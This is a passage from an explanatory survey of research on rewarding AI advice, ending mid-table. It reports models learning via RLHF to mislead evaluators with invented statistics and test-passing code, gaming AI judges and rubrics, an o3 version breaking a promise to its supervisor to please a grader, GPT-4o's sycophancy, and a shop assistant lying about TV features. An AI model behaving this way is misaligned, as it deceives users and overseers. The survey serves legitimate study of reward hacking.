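The markers were better at finding weak forecasts than at picking out the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

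### What human readers rewarded

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters who had already forecast the same questions rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Across the 5,190 rationales with enough ratings, the average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the markers.

The raters mostly favored the right features, such as reliance on facts over gut feeling, but they gave the features the wrong weights. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to forecast accuracy. They barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast after controlling for the other features. They also often disagreed with each other, and the average correlation between two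 raters' scores was only 0.33.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, who saw the rationale without the probability. GPT-4o was given both, and one of its most informative markers was whether the rationale fitted the forecast. Its training data may also have included the outcomes, since the events happened years before it was trained, and this could have led it to give lower scores to arguments for things that never happened.

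A second dataset avoids the memory problem because its questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended. It contains 42,809 rationales from a different study, with new forecasters and a new rating scale. Karvetski and colleagues applied the marker score without refitting it. The table gives correlations with accuracy.

| Data | Markers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
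| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the later study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did. The raters scored how much a rationale helped them revise their own forecast. That may be a better question than how well the rationale followed a checklist, but the studies differed in too many ways to tell. Length was the feature most closely related to these raters' scores, at 0.53. The markers predicted forecasters' accuracy better than the ratings did in both datasets, though the difference in the tournament could be due to chance.

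Readers' opinions of a rationale therefore provide some information about accuracy, as the optimists predicted. The amount depends on who is rating and what question they answer.

### If a model trained on these scores

The tournament's forecasters wrote their rationales about ten years before the sixty markers existed, so nobody had trained them to score well on the markers. The correlations describe people who were trying to be accurate, whereas a model trained on the scores would be optimized to raise them.

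Suppose a developer applies mild selection, collecting 16 rationales at a time and keeping the one that people rate highest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the winner's rating is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the relationships are also linear, multiplying by the tournament correlations gives a rough estimate of the effect. The chosen rationales would be about 1.1 standard deviations longer than average (1.77 × 0.62), but their forecasts would be only about 0.12 standard deviations more accurate (1.77 × 0.07). Choosing by the markers instead would improve accuracy by about 0.41 standard deviations, though the gain would probably be smaller in practice because the marker score is a poor guide to differences among forecasts that are already decent.

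Training could also break the correlations. The strongest sign of accuracy for a single forecast was a rationale that agreed with it, and a model can produce one by picking any number and then arguing for it. It can avoid the marker for extreme confidence by replacing "will not happen" with "seems unlikely" while leaving the forecast at 1%. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that people may write rationales after making up their minds. They also found that forecasters randomly assigned to training in probability scored higher on markers such as statistical reasoning. This supports the idea that better methods raise the scores, but it doesn't show that training a model to score higher would improve its methods.

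Karvetski and colleagues didn't train a model on either score. The experiments that did train models to satisfy a grader mostly used tasks with known answers, so researchers could check whether the answers improved along with the grades.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF by asking people to judge 250 outputs from each version, without telling them which version had produced each output. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the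 programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the coding task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. In all three cases, correctness barely changed, but people approved a larger share of the answers.

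| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training, but afterwards they were consistent and cited invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when they failed most of the official tests.

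Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "not sure" because the reward had not trained the model to explain itself well. The contrast suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not the training method.

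The reading experiment may exaggerate the problem because the model trained on the question and the two options without the passage. It had little to base a correct answer on, but it could always make its argument more convincing. An adviser that can look up evidence has more ways to raise its score honestly. However, a model forecasting the next decade is in much the same position as one that hasn't seen the passage.

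### AI judges and school mathematics

Many developers now use AI judges instead of people, and the same thing can happen with them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them for convincing a judge that hadn't seen the correct answer. The table shows what happened to a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps. Accuracy and acceptance were measured on problems it hadn't trained on.

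| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters (Llama) | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters (Qwen) | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| The correct answer | 61% → 65% | no judge |

Better judges limited the loss of accuracy, but none clearly improved it. The largest judge accepted one answer in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An even smaller model fell from 33% to 2% correct under the weakest judge. The judge explains this decline but not the model's failure to learn, since the model didn't clearly improve when Wang rewarded correct answers either.

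Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model to satisfy one judge also made its wrong answers more convincing to other judges. Zhou had a model judge its own answers and train on the verdicts, in a format that prevented it from reasoning at length. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, and three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of them, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's scores didn't become inflated.

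The size of the problem depends on how often the model is right. Let a be its accuracy, t the share of right answers the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge's acceptance rate is then a × t + (1 − a) × f, and

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The difference can't exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Zhou's model reached 74. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly got right, training produced no inflation. The formula doesn't apply directly to forecasts, because they are probabilities rather than right or wrong answers, but it suggests the risk is greatest on questions the model can rarely answer correctly.

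Zhou greatly reduced the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. This works because the judge can solve school mathematics. A judge of ten-year forecasts could only offer another forecast. (A later section covers remedies, including debate between AI critics.)

### Rubrics in medicine and science

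*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested whether it is safer to give the judge a rubric, so that it only has to check specific criteria. The test used medical and scientific questions, which are closer to advice than arithmetic is. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that had no part in the training graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

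Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's decision as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong decisions rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't increase over time.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), credited a point that the answer never stated (35%), or accepted an answer that was on topic but didn't make the required claim (29%). A judge of strategy memos could easily make the same mistakes. If the rubric requires a memo to say how a rival will respond and why, the judge might still credit one that names a response without giving a reason.

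A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

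The decline probably came from the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so they can't be sure that the imbalance caused the decline. A rubric for advice would be hard to balance, though, because it is much easier to list what a good memo should mention than every way it could mislead.

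### A warning from the model's own probabilities

The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric along with the question and sampled ten answers. They then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

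Both terms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). If they are −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, the gap is −0.3, so the rubric makes each token about e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely on average. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it.

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end of training. The gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric scores. Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and those scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

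But the gap only shows whether the model is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have continued training even though judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

### What a model learns from its judge

A judge's mistakes do limited harm if the model learns them only for its training questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of these mistakes carry over to new questions. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

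Training on judgments about single answers hardly changed how the model answered other questions. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, but the error didn't carry over to others. Even accurate judgments, from an answer key or a much stronger judge, corrected only about one additional answer per hundred new questions.

When a judge rejected most correct answers to one kind of question, the model did learn to refuse other questions of that kind. One strict judge accepted only answers it rated at least 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance. The training set contained twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of them. Afterwards the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, but still answered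 questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. In another test they changed only those twelve verdicts, from all accepted to all rejected, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

Combining judges didn't help, because they had the same doubts. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models still lost 85% and 95% of these capitals. The loss didn't show in overall accuracy or refusal rates, since models trained with equally strict graders without this bias refused about as often, but on other questions.

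The form of answers also carried over, as models whose grader favoured long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This matters for rationales because human raters favoured longer ones in both datasets that Karvetski and colleagues studied. If the pattern holds for advice, a model will learn its graders' preference for long memos more readily than their knowledge of which memos are right. It might also learn to dismiss a whole class of events, such as coups, because its graders found a few correct warnings implausible. Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and one attempt to find the same effect in a different task was inconclusive.

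### Models that work out what the grader wants

None of these models had to know that a grader existed, but more capable models can reason about what their grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects their behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

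The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on coding style, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

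Højmark and colleagues tested models on coding and honesty, not on forecasts or advice. If the habit of working out what a judge wants carries over to those tasks, convincing explanations will be harder to interpret. A model that has only learned one judge's weaknesses may fail to impress a judge with different ones, but a model that works out what each new reader wants could write a decisive memo for one ministry and a cautious one for another, based on the same analysis.

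### Accurate predictions with poor explanations

Rewarding accuracy avoids this problem but can leave the explanation worthless. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea both when it was presented first and when it was presented second, so random guessing would score 25%.

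The untrained model scored 25% when it reasoned before answering. A version trained only with rewards for correct predictions and the right format reached 73%, but it stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before its answer. They then trained other versions, first on a small set of explanations from published papers and then with rewards for correct predictions. One training algorithm produced coherent reasons, but with another the reasons shrank to remarks such as calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Both versions scored 71%, so accuracy alone couldn't show which one gave reasons worth checking.

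## Whether people reward confident and agreeable advice over good advice

People who use an AI adviser grade it when they rate an answer or pick the better of two. Unlike hired graders, they sometimes find out whether the advice was good. Psychologists have studied how people treat human advisers in similar situations, and the results depend heavily on whether people discover the adviser's mistakes.

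### When confidence pays

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After a first guess, each participant saw an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise the guess. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Half had an adviser who was right about all five, and the rest had one who was wrong about all five. At the end they rated their adviser's credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible.

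| Adviser | Right every time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unsure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones, but it made no significant difference to how far participants moved their guesses towards either kind of adviser's estimate. They moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimate and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

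A second experiment with 377 people varied how much participants could learn about their adviser. Those who learned nothing moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Another group could give up a prize-draw ticket to find out how accurate the adviser was. Confidence discouraged them from checking, as they did so an average of 0.63 times over five photographs if the adviser was confident and 1.58 times if the adviser was unsure.

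*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found a similar reversal with witnesses. According to The Psychologist, people at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, but found the less confident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a good sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. For a ten-year forecast, that evidence may arrive after the decision.

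### Training a shop assistant on first impressions

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what a chatbot learns from ratings given before the outcome. They simulated people choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. Only the chatbot could see the eight features of each of the three options, so the user had to ask about them before picking one option or none.

The researchers could calculate how well each choice served the user. Choosing nothing scored 0, and an option without the feature the user needed scored −1. If the user chose a suitable option, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,800 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $900 would score 0.5.

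Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B as a shop assistant. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose the better service from pairs of conversations, and these choices were used for training. After standard RLHF, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it when neither did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course simulations, which used Llama-3-8B.

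### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the failure by separating two estimates of the user's utility, U:

- foresight value = average of U over the states of the world that the user considers possible after the conversation
- hindsight value = average of U over the states that a world model considers possible without having seen the conversation

A world model here is a language model that simulates what happens next. Both values take into account what the user decides to do.

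Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest assistant persuades the customer that the cheapest television has a 90% chance of being suitable. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. The dishonest assistant is therefore rated higher than the honest one if ratings are based on foresight, but lower if they are based on hindsight.

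In hindsight simulation, the user makes a decision, the world model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before rating the assistant. The assistant can still influence what the user buys, but it can no longer make a bad purchase look good to the rater. With this change, the Llama-2-7B assistant reached a true utility of 0.18 instead of −0.71. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately, true utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do limited harm because they don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

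This argument works better for advice about televisions than for advice about strategy. If a simulator consistently overestimates how well sanctions work, an adviser can earn high ratings by steering every user towards sanctions, without saying anything false about sanctions. The shopping simulation largely avoids this problem because a table records whether each television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

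### What human shoppers noticed

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of the simulated scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Everyone rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and all participants gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

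| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have considered the two assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

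The human study shows that first impressions can miss a large difference in quality. An AI model supplied the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show that people's own ratings would have taught the assistant to mislead them. The assistants were also small, and the participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them, not spending their own money on something they needed.

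### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

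The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction and released the update. Because user approval had also been part of the training, it was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to seek approval.

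Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if trial users liked the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help when bad advice eventually disappoints people, but some users may stay happy with a flattering model for years.

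The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. Because OpenAI combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Where reward models depart from people

A language model usually learns people's preferences through a reward model, which can distort them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied this distortion for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they compared the preferences of people, four reward models and three AI judges on 100 pairs of answers, taking the majority vote of three people for each pair.

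The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For lists, they disagreed on only around 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. The reward models favoured sycophantic responses about as much as people did. The AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

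The finding on vagueness matters most for advice. In one example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer makes more claims, but a reader couldn't easily prove any of them wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labelers may therefore penalize such claims less. An adviser trained with one of these reward models could become vaguer than its users would like.

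The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers used lists, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If an answer with jargon beats an otherwise equal one 54.4% of the time, the standard reward model gives it a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Even this small bonus would make best-of-N selection pick the answer with jargon every time.

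Jargon may also have accompanied something labelers did value, such as expertise. In the rewritten pairs, which were meant to hold everything else constant, people preferred jargon less strongly than in the training data.

### How stable the preferences are

Training on comparisons assumes that people have fairly stable preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

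These inconsistencies were partly systematic. In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they expect more trouble with questions about values and with controversial advice.

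In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people remember what they preferred. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

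A real training system records the original choice, so this doesn't mean that 91% of preference data is wrong. But it shows that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check on whether they had good reasons. AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost never accepted the claim. But when Wu pressed judges to abandon their choice, the median judge gave in 91% of the time.

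Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for a routine check to catch. Reversing half of them at random removed all information about which answer people preferred. Using the resulting reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, yet the top score still rose as the number of candidates grew. The scores also tracked answer length more closely, so the reward model had come to rely on a superficial feature.

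### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who discover such a bias can try to penalize it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted a length penalty that grew with the number of tokens in each answer.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
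| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer. An adviser trained with the same penalty might keep its recommendation but drop the sentence about when not to follow it.

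Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or removes something useful, even if the test includes the real quality of every answer. They construct several cases that differ only in the language model that training starts from. The test results are identical, but training succeeds in some cases and fails in others because it leads to new answers that the fixed set doesn't represent.

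Developers can detect the problem by using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then measuring both the quality of the results and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all the necessary evidence.

The same concern applies to the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 AI responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalizing agreement could make answers longer. Penalizing length could also make answers more agreeable, but in the training experiment the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

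Bharadwaj and colleagues had mixed results with a different correction. They trained reward models on extra examples in which the worse answer had more of an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points on vagueness and 17 on jargon, but rose by about 4 on sycophancy and 5 on lists. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because before this training the models had not rewarded either feature more than people did.

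### What satisfied users can still teach

User satisfaction still contains useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the shopping study, people lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant once they saw the outcome. Sah and colleagues' participants also followed accurate advisers more closely when they could see the results for free. These findings support the optimists' prediction that users learn which advice helps them, provided the results arrive soon and cost little to check. When checking cost one prize ticket, 56% of participants never checked.

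People don't seem to dislike uncertain advice in itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advisers who gave probabilities or a range of outcomes. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

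In most of the studies reported by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were at least as likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval as when it did not. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective people consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers also seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next.

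These results are compatible with the weight-guessing experiments. An adviser who is only 30% confident about the weight of a person in view may seem not to know the answer, whereas one who gives an election a 60–40 split may seem to understand how close it is. An AI adviser could therefore report honest probabilities without losing its users. But users who like probabilities still can't tell whether 60% is correct, so their approval might teach a model to present uncertainty well but not to estimate probabilities accurately.

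Newer models may also hedge more and flatter less than the small ones Liang and colleagues trained, but the 2026 evidence is mixed. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RLHF without a length penalty didn't make the model more confident. Wu's AI judges, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, usually gave in to pressure. Neither experiment covered the strongest models of late 2026 or measured how they advise people. More hedging would be an improvement only if models expressed more doubt about the answers that turn out to be wrong.

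## Judging strategic decisions by how they turned out

Developers who distrust both graders' judgments and user satisfaction could score strategic advice by its results, such as whether sanctions led the other side to negotiate. But results partly reflect luck, which can make a decision look better or worse than it was. How much a model can learn from results depends on how much luck affects them and whether its effects average out.

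### How a result colours the judgment of a decision

People find it hard to ignore the result of a decision, even when it is no evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this with five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They told participants everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds, and varied only the result, so any effect of the result on participants' ratings of the decision was outcome bias.

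In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave his physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no, although those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

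The third experiment used gambles, so nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had known more. Forty people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

| Choice | Result | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Take $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Take $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

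The last two rows matter for AI training because a simulation can show graders what the other option would have produced. In those rows, that information made the ratings less fair, since people marked down the safe choice when the gamble happened to succeed. Graders who use simulations need to see many runs of each option.

In the fifth experiment, participants read about a student who drew a card from one of two decks and would win money if it was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The student who lost both draws had therefore made a better decision than the student who won both. Yet when the student won both draws, 13 of 29 participants became more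 willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one result, as usually happens in real life. Ratings averaged 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is a 71–78% chance that someone who saw a success would give a higher rating than someone who saw a failure. Among people who said that results shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is very uncertain (0.21 to 1.08). Lewis and Simmons (2019) call the bias pervasive and cite demonstrations in other areas, including ethics.

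### Whether AI judges have the same weakness

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested AI judges for similar biases by labelling answers as the work of an expert, a person or a language model, or as old or new. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as new or as an expert's, but didn't acknowledge the labels' influence. Some of Baron and Hershey's students didn't acknowledge their bias either. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four showed the bias.

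Letting an AI judge check the facts doesn't always protect it from bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge gave the transfer a failing score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for twelve biases and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several.

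None of these studies measured outcome bias itself. But news that a plan succeeded could sway an AI judge much as an expert's opinion does, so developers shouldn't assume that the judge will ignore the outcome.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes worth considering. Their participants knew everything the decision-maker knew, which is rarely true of a minister judging an adviser. If a risky proposal works, the adviser may have had good reasons that the minister never heard. Results also help people estimate the odds in similar cases. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. An AI adviser trained to impress graders is a similar case, because it can produce a convincing rationale for almost any plan but can't as easily make the plan succeed.

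One result should usually change our opinion of an adviser only a little. Suppose half of all advisers recommend plans that succeed 60% of the time, and the other half's plans succeed 50% of the time. After one success, the chance that an adviser is one of the better ones rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. After one failure, it falls to about 44%.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and someone tries each once. The better one succeeds while the worse one fails 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Otherwise, both succeed or both fail. So when only one strategy succeeds, it is the worse one 40% of the time.

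| Trials of each | Better strategy ahead | Tie | Worse strategy ahead |
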